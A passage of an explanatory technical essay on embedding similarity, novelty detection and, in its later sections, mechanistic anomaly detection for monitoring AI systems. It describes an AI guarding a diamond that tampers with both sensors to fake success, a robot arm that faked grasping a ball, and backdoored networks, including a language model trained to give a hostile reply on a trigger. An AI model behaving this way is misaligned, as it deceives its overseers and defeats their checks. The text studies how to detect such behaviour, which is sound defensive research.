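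A simple correction subtracts from each gallery item's score its average similarity to a varied set of inputs. If the politician's similarity to the three-legged man is 0.64 and his average is also 0.64, his corrected score is 0. Another three-legged person with a similarity of 0.50 to the man and an average of 0.42 would have a corrected score of 0.08 and now rank higher. Subtracting the common direction from every embedding, as Deng and colleagues did with the cluster of unrecognisable faces, can have a similar effect. Both corrections depend on the pictures used to estimate the average, and both can remove any useful information the common direction carries.

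### From a score to a decision

A threshold turns a score into a decision by accepting every pair above a certain similarity. This requires scores to be comparable across searches, whereas a ranking only requires them to be comparable within one search. Suppose the right picture scores 0.5 and the best wrong picture scores 0.3 in one search, while in another search the corresponding scores are 0.9 and 0.7. Both searches rank the right picture first, but any threshold low enough to accept the right picture in the first search also accepts the wrong one in the second.

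A threshold also does not carry over from one encoder to another. In the recommender example, a threshold of 0.5 would accept items A and B as similar in one version and reject them in the other two, although all three versions make identical predictions. The chance that a match is correct depends on how often right and wrong pairs score above the threshold, and on how many of each the program compares, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean that a match has an 80 percent chance of being correct.

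Face recognition shows how much the number of comparisons matters. Before Deng and colleagues corrected for unrecognisable faces, their system accepted 54.6 percent of pairs of photographs showing the same person and one in 100,000 pairs showing strangers. At these rates, if half the pairs checked show the same person, more than 99.99 percent of the accepted pairs are genuine.

Now suppose the system searches a gallery of a million people, and the person in the new photograph is in the gallery half the time. With the same encoder and threshold as before, each search produces an average of about ten false matches and 0.5 × 0.546 = 0.27 genuine ones, so fewer than 3 percent of the matches are correct.

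If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the gallery contains N strangers, the chance of at least one false match in a search is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This assumes the comparisons are independent. With f at one in 100,000, the chance is about 1 percent for a gallery of 1,000 and 63 percent for a gallery of 100,000. Showing only the highest-scoring match helps if the person is in the gallery, because the genuine match will often score highest. If the person is absent, every match is false, including the highest-scoring one.

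In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched some of the members. The error rate per comparison in such a test is the number of false matches divided by the number of comparisons, which is the number of people tested times the number of photographs each person is compared with. Even a very low rate can affect many of the people tested. For example, comparing 400 people with 10,000 photographs takes 4 million comparisons, so a false-match rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 40 false matches, affecting up to a tenth of the people.

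A stricter threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine ones. It can't remove errors that come from the embeddings, such as the high similarity between blurred photographs of strangers. Hubs can cause many false matches with the same few gallery items, so the average error rate understates the risk for some people and overstates it for others. Choosing a threshold requires scores from the kind of photographs and the size of gallery that the system will use, and a judgement about which error does more harm.

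## Detecting novelty by distance from familiar examples

A face search accepts a match when two embeddings are close enough. A novelty detector flags an input when its embedding is far from those of familiar examples, so it may accept the three-legged man as familiar if his embedding lies near the politician's.

### Kinds of novelty

Out-of-distribution inputs are of kinds that the training data did not contain. Masana and colleagues call them "novelties" if they are related to the training classes and "anomalies" if they are not. For a network trained on dog breeds, a new breed is a novelty and random noise is an anomaly. Masana and colleagues also count modifications of a known class as novelties, so a person with three legs would be a novelty if "person" were a known class. Many benchmarks make a similar distinction between "near" and "far" cases.

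*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts from covariate shifts. A semantic shift introduces a class the network has no label for, such as an airplane shown to a network that sorts cats from dogs. A covariate shift changes an input's appearance but not its correct label, as when a cartoon of a cat replaces a photograph.

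The three-legged man's extra leg is a change of style if the task's labels are "person" and "dog", but it puts him in a new class if the labels are types of anatomy.

### Two distance scores

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score an input by its distance from the training examples. They divide every embedding by its length and find the *k*-th closest training embedding, z₍ₖ₎, to the new embedding z:

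rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A larger value suggests a more novel input. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. With k = 50, one odd gallery picture cannot make a new input look familiar. The photograph of the three-legged man would look familiar only if 50 gallery photographs were near it, which could happen if the gallery were full of photographs of political speeches.

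*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from a tolerated false-alarm rate α. The method computes the distance rₖ for each of n familiar examples, sorts these distances in ascending order and takes the one at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 examples and a tolerated rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 950th distance, and 50 familiar examples lie beyond it. Because the method uses no novel examples to set the threshold, it doesn't show how many novel inputs the detector will miss.

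Researchers measure the miss rate afterwards on test images, usually with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms. They also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The Mahalanobis score takes account of how much familiar embeddings vary in each direction. For each class c it uses the average embedding μ_c, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

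M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the numbers vary independently, this is the sum of the squared distances from the nearest class average, with each number's distance measured in standard deviations.

The Mahalanobis score can reveal a difference that barely affects Euclidean distance. In the four-feature example, an extra leg changed the fourth number by only 0.1. If that number has a standard deviation of 0.02 among familiar photographs, the three-legged man is 5 standard deviations from the average, which adds 25 to his Mahalanobis score.

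But variation in the embedding's other numbers can hide the 25. If the embedding has 512 independent, normally distributed numbers, a familiar photograph scores 512 on average, and 5 percent of familiar photographs score above about 566. A picture of an otherwise ordinary three-legged man scores about 537 on average, so the detector flags only about one in five such pictures. A detector that used the fourth number alone would flag nearly all of them, but its designer would have to know in advance which number to use.

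Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on the same CIFAR-10 network. On average, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29 percent of novel images and the Mahalanobis score missed 38 percent, but the results varied widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis score did better on pictures of house numbers, missing 9 percent compared with 28 percent for the nearest-neighbour score, and worse on pictures of places, missing 84 percent compared with 48 percent.

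Training with a contrastive loss reduced the nearest-neighbour score's average miss rate to 11 percent. The score still missed 39 percent of images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small pictures in 100 other categories.

### Why identical embeddings defeat every score

Both scores depend on an input only through its embedding. Let f be the encoder and g any score computed from the embedding. If a novel input x* and a familiar input x have the same embedding, then:

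g(f(x*)) = g(f(x))

Any threshold therefore flags both inputs or neither, whatever the formula for g. The same is true of any score computed from the same embedding, even if it isn't a distance. Examples include a classifier's confidence and the output of a detector trained on thousands of novel examples.

Near-matches are less hopeless. If two embeddings are ε apart, the triangle inequality implies that their distances to any gallery item differ by at most ε, and therefore:

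|rₖ(f(x*)) − rₖ(f(x))| ≤ ε

For example, two embeddings of length one with a cosine of 0.999 are about 0.045 apart. If the familiar input's score is more than 0.045 below the threshold, the detector also accepts the novel input. The Mahalanobis score can change more. Its square root can change by up to ε/σ, where σ is the smallest standard deviation in any direction. With σ = 0.02, a difference of 0.1 can change the square root by 5, as in the leg example.

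Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with about 95 percent accuracy, but it gave dogs nearly the same embeddings as cats, because nothing in training required it to separate them. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

They also estimated how much familiar and novel embeddings still overlap in larger networks by training a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier was trained on examples of both, whereas a real detector would have no novel examples. Even so, for a large DINOv2 encoder, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of novel ImageNet-like pictures. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a linear classifier can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

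If an embedding has lost the difference between a new input and familiar examples, the detector needs another source of information. An earlier layer of the same network may still separate them. A different encoder may too, as DINOv2 did for the photographs that CLIP placed close together. The raw images contain every difference, but comparing them usefully by their pixels is hard.

Another option is to keep separate embeddings for different parts of the image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) computes nearest-neighbour distances at each location, so an unfamiliar object can stand out even when the rest of the scene is familiar. This method may still miss a third leg, because each part of it could look like part of an ordinary leg, and only its relation to the rest of the body would be new.

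### Limiting how far an encoder can shrink distances

One proposed remedy for feature collapse, the merging of novel inputs with familiar ones, limits how much the encoder may shrink or stretch distances. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the condition as:

K_L d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_U d(x, y)

Here d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same embedding, and the upper bound prevents small changes, such as a little noise, from moving the embedding far.

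*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, introduces DUQ, a method that uses a gradient penalty to discourage the network's output from changing too slowly or too quickly as the input changes. On a simple two-dimensional problem, omitting the penalty or making it one-sided gave much worse estimates of uncertainty.

The penalty was difficult to use in larger networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train to a reasonable standard with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers attributed this to the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

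Spectral normalisation can also limit shrinking in a residual network, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, the block's output h(x) = x + g(x) satisfies:

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

Each block's correction can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs to that block. This guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

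Real encoders must give some different images the same embedding, so the lower bound can at best hold for the images that matter, rather than for every possible image.

Mukhoti and colleagues combined spectral normalisation with a score similar to Mahalanobis distance, a method they call DDU. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC on three sets of novel pictures:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
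|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's uncertainty | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Uncertainty of five networks combined | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did better than the ordinary classifier on all three sets and about as well as the five networks. But DDU changed both the encoder and the score, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from limiting distances. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, includes both DUQ and DDU and calls DDU's distance bounds approximate.

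Distance between raw images is not a good measure of novelty either. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and an extra leg in a photograph changes 2 percent of the pixels by 0.5. The average squared change is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005. Brightening the entire photograph by 0.1 gives 0.1² = 0.01, twice as much. An encoder that preserved pixel distances exactly would therefore move the embedding further when the photograph was brightened than when the leg was added.

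The lower bound can still be useful, because it only has to prevent the leg from disappearing. It cannot give the leg as much importance as people would. That would require a more meaningful distance between inputs, perhaps one learned from people's similarity judgements.

### When all the training pictures are of one kind

An encoder can also fail to separate images that look nothing alike. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a single kind of picture, or domain, such as slides of colon tissue. Every training picture is a tissue slide, so recognising tissue slides in general does not help the network tell one type of tissue from another.

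They represent training as the minimisation of:

I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

Here x is the picture, z its embedding, y its class, I the mutual information and β a positive weight. Suppose x consists of two independent parts, x_d for the domain and x_y for the class. Keeping information about x_d increases the first term without increasing the second, so the best embedding has I(x_d; z) = 0. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse.

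Real training need not discard so much, as they acknowledge. The theorem also does not directly apply to detection, because the loss covers only training pictures, which all come from one domain. It does not determine what the encoder does with pictures from another domain.

They tested the idea on 11 single-domain data sets, holding out a third of the classes from each. The table gives average miss rates at 5 percent false alarms for ten of these sets, using a ResNet-50 that already had general image training before they trained it further on each domain:

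| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours in the trained network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in unmodified DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 check, then nearest neighbours in the trained network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

DINOv2 was excellent at recognising images from a different domain but worse at finding new classes within the same domain. Using both encoders together nearly matched the better of the two in each column.

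On colon tissue, the classifier's confidence missed 53.0 percent of pictures from other domains, but the nearest-neighbour score missed only 13.2 percent. The trained networks' embeddings therefore still contained much of the information that distinguishes the domains, but the confidence score made poor use of it.

The second encoder's threshold also has to be chosen carefully. Yang and colleagues set it to accept 99 percent of the training pictures. In a collection of rock pictures, unusual examples, including one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high, and the combined detector missed 52.5 percent of pictures from other domains. Accepting 98 percent of the training pictures instead reduced the miss rate to 27.9 percent.

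The three-legged man would be a new case in a familiar domain for an encoder trained on photographs of people. The DINOv2 check did not improve detection of such cases.

### The Familiarity Hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that successful novelty detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

They focus on a score called the maximum logit. A classifier's last layer multiplies each feature's activation zⱼ by a weight for class k, then adds up the results to give that class's logit:

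ℓₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₙzₙ

The detector flags an input if its highest logit is low. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes had an average of about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for pictures of the four unfamiliar classes.

A logit could be low because features that normally raise it are missing or because unusual features reduce it. To find out which mattered more, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each familiar picture but left the background sharp. Features whose activation then changed must have depended at least partly on the object.

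For the novel picture with the highest novelty score, features that normally detect the object and raise the logit contributed 6.23 less to it than they do on average for familiar pictures. Features that normally stay low when the object is present, and reduce the logit when they rise, accounted for a further drop of 1.11. The other two types of object feature together accounted for only 0.18. Across all 857 novel pictures, missing activity in the first type of feature produced nearly all the variation in the score.

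Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. One was that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis score because it uses only the features relevant to each class. It did on all five of their data sets, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.732 against 0.515 on a difficult version of ImageNet.

They also expected that covering part of a familiar object would cause false alarms, because it hides familiar features. To test this, they blurred the familiar objects instead of covering them, and compared them with sharp pictures of novel ones. The AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell blurred familiar objects from novel ones.

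Their last prediction was that learning more categories would improve detection. Training on 80 extra CIFAR-100 categories raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This is weaker support for the hypothesis, because more varied training could improve a detector whether it responded to missing features or to new ones.

Under this hypothesis, the detector could treat the three-legged man as more familiar than an ordinary person, because he has every usual feature and an extra leg. Suppose the logit for "person" adds 2 for a head, 2 for a torso, 2 for a pair of arms and 1 for each leg. An ordinary person scores 8, a one-legged person 7 and the three-legged man 9. If the leg feature only records whether any leg is present, he scores the same as an ordinary person. He would look novel only if the extra leg lowered the contribution of another feature, such as one for the usual outline of a body.

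These scores are invented, so the result is only a prediction. It suggests that such detectors should find missing parts more easily than extra ones. But Alzahrani and colleagues found that vision-language models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. Those models were counting parts, however, and their errors could have arisen in the language model.

Dietterich and Guyer point out that a familiar object can also prevent a different, novel object in the same picture from being detected, because the familiar object's features keep the logit high. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. That could help with a strange animal beside the politician, but not with the extra leg, which is part of a familiar kind of object.

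Later results on the first prediction are mixed. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.843, against 0.667 for the Mahalanobis score. In near-novelty results from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis score did better, at 0.790 against 0.683 for the maximum logit.

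*Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each embedding by its length before computing the Mahalanobis score. This gave the best result in 30 of 44 cases on ImageNet, which suggests that the original score did poorly at least partly because of scaling. This weakens the first prediction but doesn't refute the hypothesis, since missing familiar features can also increase the distance.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, offer another explanation for the weaker activations of novel inputs. Late in training, a classifier tends to arrange its classes in directions as far apart as possible, which requires the embeddings of familiar inputs to lie some distance from zero. Training doesn't push novel inputs away from zero in this way, so their embeddings tend to stay closer to it. This fits the Familiarity Hypothesis, because in both accounts novel inputs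 lack something that training gave to familiar ones.

### Are detectors answering the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should test whether an input came from a different source than the training data, and that detectors based on classifiers test something else. A distance score measures how unusual an embedding is, and a confidence score measures how sure the classifier is of the label.

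They found that irrelevant directions in the embedding cause much of the error in the Mahalanobis score, as in the example with 512 numbers. When they used the novel images to help choose which directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer who does not know what the novel inputs will look like cannot reliably choose which directions to keep.

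Even a perfect description of the familiar data may not give the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by value, with higher values treated as more novel, gives about 0.92 because the novel inputs tend to be higher. If the novel inputs had mean −2 instead, the same rule would give about 0.08.

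Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Their argument shows that these detectors have no general guarantee of success, not that they always fail. Some score very high on benchmarks, though how much those scores mean depends on how researchers choose the novel pictures.

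### When benchmark rankings collapse

A common test treats some classes of a data set as familiar and holds out the others as novel. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class in turn from three ten-class data sets. They applied three standard detectors, including nearest-neighbour distance, to raw pixels and to embeddings from an encoder trained without labels.

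On CIFAR-10 pixels, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43 percent of cases, meaning that in those cases the detector tended to rank the novel class as more normal than the familiar ones. With the learned embeddings, this happened in 50 percent of cases. It can happen when the held-out class lies in a crowded part of the space and some familiar pictures lie at its edges.

Reversing a detector's scores would improve its results for those classes but make them worse for the others. A user would not know which kind of novelty to expect, so they could not know when to reverse the scores.

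Ascárate and colleagues propose checking neighbourhood class leakage, the average share of a picture's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. On CIFAR-10 pixels, leakage was 76 percent, not far below the 90 percent that random neighbours would give with ten equally sized classes, which also supports the objection to pixel distance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, leakage was 24 percent and only 3 percent of the AUROCs were below 0.5.

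The pattern was similar in the learned embeddings, though leakage did not predict every difference between data sets. These results cover only three data sets and one type of encoder, so they do not show how often rankings would reverse in CLIP or DINOv3.

### How well current detectors do

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares recent detectors on many sets of novel pictures for networks that recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table shows the best AUROC on each set, along with results for smaller samples from which people had removed pictures containing a familiar object:

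| Novel pictures | Best AUROC, full set | Best AUROC, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SSB-easy, categories meant to be easier | 0.921 | 0.986 |
| SSB-hard, categories meant to be harder | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | not applicable |

The last set contains 655 of ImageNet's own validation images. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector with the lowest miss rate on this set missed 65.0 percent of them, compared with 1.2 percent for the plants. The large improvement on SSB-easy after cleaning suggests that some apparent misses were pictures that contained something familiar.

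These figures overstate performance in practice because the best detector can differ from set to set, and a user has to choose one in advance. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a detector called GEN had an AUROC of 0.975 on iNaturalist and 0.806 on SSB-hard in the same comparison. In one set of results from *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the best method averaged 0.850 on near cases, missing 53 percent of them, and 0.919 on far cases, missing 37 percent.

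The sets also test mostly new categories or whole pictures of an unfamiliar kind, while the three-legged man belongs to a familiar category and differs in one part. A high score on plants is therefore weak evidence that a detector would flag him.

### False alarms on harmless changes

A threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms keeps that rate only while familiar inputs resemble the examples used to set it. Suppose the distance scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 0.66. If a new camera adds 0.1 to every score, about 26 percent of familiar inputs exceed the threshold, even though their content has not changed.

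Whether these are false alarms depends on what the detector is for. A hospital may want to know that it is receiving images from a different scanner. But a program that reads handwriting should usually cope with a new pen rather than flag every page. As Li and colleagues point out, engineers often design networks to ignore such changes, so it makes little sense to expect the same networks to detect them.

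Familiar pictures can also trigger false alarms without any change in conditions. When a photograph contains several familiar objects, a classifier may split its confidence among their labels. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors separated such pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Training a network to detect novelty can make it worse at classifying familiar things. In a method called outlier exposure, engineers train a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new kinds of content but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

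False alarms can outnumber correct detections even when a detector operates at its intended error rate, as in a large face search. If one input in 1,000 is novel, a detector that catches every novel input but has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent still raises about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

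## Anomalies in how a network reaches its output

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. It checks whether a network reached its output by the same internal process it uses on a set of trusted examples.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gave the example of a network that has learned to add and is given two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is new, but if the network adds the numbers in the usual way, an anomaly detector should not flag it.

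A network can also reach its output in an unusual way when neither the input nor the output looks unusual. For example, a program that names the people in photographs may normally recognise a particular politician by his face, but give his name to an ordinary photograph of another speaker because of the suit and the lectern.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano, states the problem more formally. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".) Let f be a network combined with some property of its output, and let E[f] be the average of f on the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] arises for the same reasons that f varies on the trusted examples.

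### A camera and a scale

Xu's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A camera reports whether an object looks like a diamond, and a scale reports whether it weighs as much as one. The system predicts what both sensors will report after each possible action, then chooses an action for which both will report a diamond. Disturbing both sensors could also make them report a diamond. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a similar failure at OpenAI, where a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

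Suppose the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. Both sensors report one at the same time in 50 percent of cases, because the diamond causes both reports. If the sensors were independent, this would happen in only 25 percent of cases.

Now suppose that when the diamond is absent, each sensor still has a 1 percent chance of reporting one, independently of the other. Both are wrong in 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 of all cases, or about one in 10,000 of the cases where both report a diamond. An explanation that leaves out this coincidence still accounts for 99.99 percent of the joint reports.

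Xu proposes looking for parts of the explanation that can be removed while the rest still accounts for, say, 99.9 percent of the behaviour in training. If the diamond is present, the remaining explanation still predicts that both sensors will report it. If someone has disturbed both sensors, the remaining explanation can account for each report but not for both occurring together, so the detector flags the case.

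Removing mechanisms this way could also remove a harmless but rare one and cause a false alarm. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### For the normal reason and for any reason

Suppose a robber appears for the first time, and the system builds a wall to stop him. A simple detector would flag both the wall and any tampering with the sensors, because neither occurred in training. Xu wants the sensors to report a diamond "for the normal reason", which is that the diamond is there, but he allows the diamond to be there "for any reason", including a new wall.

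He illustrates this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Pulling the first three builds the wall. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. Building the wall costs $3 and tampering with both sensors costs $2, so a system that looks for the cheapest way to get the right reports will tamper.

To separate the two plans, Xu also requires the explanation to account for each sensor's report separately. For the wall plan, the explanation must then include that the wall stopped the robber, since otherwise there would be no diamond to report. The usual link from the diamond to both sensors then explains the joint report. For the tampering plan, the explanation must include each lever's effect on its own sensor, but it can still leave out the rare coincidence of two disturbances. The detector therefore flags only the tampering.

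Filan objected that a plan to fool both sensors is also a common cause of their reports. Xu replied that an intention alone doesn't explain why an action works, so the explanation would still have to include how the action disturbed each sensor. He said he found this part of the idea confusing.

### Distance between activations

The simplest candidate method measures how far the network's internal activations are from its activations on trusted examples, using a distance score from novelty detection such as the Mahalanobis distance. It requires no explanation of the network, and it works if reaching an output by a different process produces sufficiently different activations.

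The first of Neyman's two objections is that simple versions of the method give every direction in the activations equal weight, although some affect the network's behaviour much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance weights directions by how much familiar activations vary along them, not by how much each direction affects the output. An unusually bright photograph could therefore look anomalous even if brightness has no effect on the network's output.

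His other objection is that the difference between normal and abnormal processing may be nonlinear. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 in normal processing and −1 in abnormal processing. The four normal combinations are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If they are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated, so every combination has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The abnormal combination (−1, −1, −1) has the same distance. Distance to the nearest trusted example would reveal the difference here, but random variation in hundreds of other activations could hide it.

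Neyman would instead find the features, such as a product of three activations, that explain why the network does well on trusted examples, and then look for outliers in those features. This requires a formal account of what counts as an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center was still developing.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues used distances between activations to reject strange or harmful requests to a language model. Their score was a simplified form of the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced to better detect novel inputs that resemble familiar ones.

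The filter screened requests, so it was closer to ordinary novelty detection than to a test of how a model reaches its answer. But Bai and colleagues also give a reason to want such a test: people who rate a model's answers stop penalising its errors once those errors become subtle enough.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

To test detectors, researchers need a network that reaches its answers by two known processes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name such as Alice and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name such as Bob. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, which describes an earlier version of these models, Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer.

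The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of text. In the main setting, they built each detector only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with both kinds of name. They used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names separate, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Detection had usually been easier with only one name of each kind.

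The Mahalanobis distance between activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.936 and 0.791. The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average and best AUROC across detectors for three of them:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
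| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some failures occurred because Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob on a few tasks. But detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where it had learned to do so. Sentiment is the clearer failure, because the correct answers to the population questions also changed drastically, by accident, between easy and hard questions.

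On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree, so the detectors were not simply detecting wrong answers. Where Alice and Bob agree, the model reaches a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to find. However, the model's activations must also differ between the two kinds of name, and a detector could respond to that difference rather than to the faulty rule.

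Johnston and colleagues also tested features that partly address Neyman's first objection. They estimated how much changing each part of the network would affect its choice between "yes" and "no", then applied the Mahalanobis distance to those effects instead of the activations. The average AUROC rose slightly on Mistral, to 0.827, but fell to 0.639 on Llama. The effects sometimes gave a weak signal where the activations gave none, but a simple combination of the two did not improve the results.

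Anomalies were harder to detect in Llama, the more capable model. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite trend: detection became easier in larger models. Two models are too few to tell whether the trend has reversed. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

### Explaining an output with trusted examples

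In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare inputs by how the network's behavior on them depends on its weights, rather than by their activations. One reason is that people can deliberately make a network's activations look normal.

One method makes many small changes to the network's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, treating the network's original answer to the new input as correct. If the network handles the new input and a trusted example in the same way, the two losses should rise and fall together. The method flags the new input if its loss has a low correlation with the losses on the trusted examples.

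For example, suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted picture of an airplane by 2, −1, 1 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new picture by 4, −2, 2 and −4, the correlation between the two sets of numbers is 1, which suggests that the network recognises both airplanes by the same features, perhaps their wings. If they alter it by 1, 2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the network may have classified the new picture as an airplane for another reason.

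Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a network. A backdoored image network classifies ordinary pictures normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer if a picture contains a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern. They scored each defence by:

(reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures + 1) / 2

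A negative reduction or loss counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 95 to 5 percent and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

Across 25 combinations of attack and data set, the best version of their method that judges each picture as it arrives scored 0.928 on average, compared with 0.833 for the best earlier defence. Comparing all the test pictures with one another raised the score to 0.972. In these tests, 5 percent of the training pictures contained the trigger. When only 0.1 percent did, the method scored 0.63, little better than the 0.59 of the strongest earlier defence. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which a user who had never seen the attack couldn't do.

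The improvement was larger on a language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to give a fixed hostile reply when a user's biography indicated a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other activation-based detectors. But the hostile reply was itself unusual, and searching for the phrase would have separated the two kinds of case perfectly. The image tests are closer to the diamond example, because the backdoor in those tests produces an ordinary label.

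The method takes more computation than measuring distances between activations because it samples many sets of weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation-based detector first, then using their method to confirm its alarms. Their method also needs trusted examples on which the network is known to use its normal process, and a correct answer does not guarantee that the network used it.

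### When two inputs use the same mechanism

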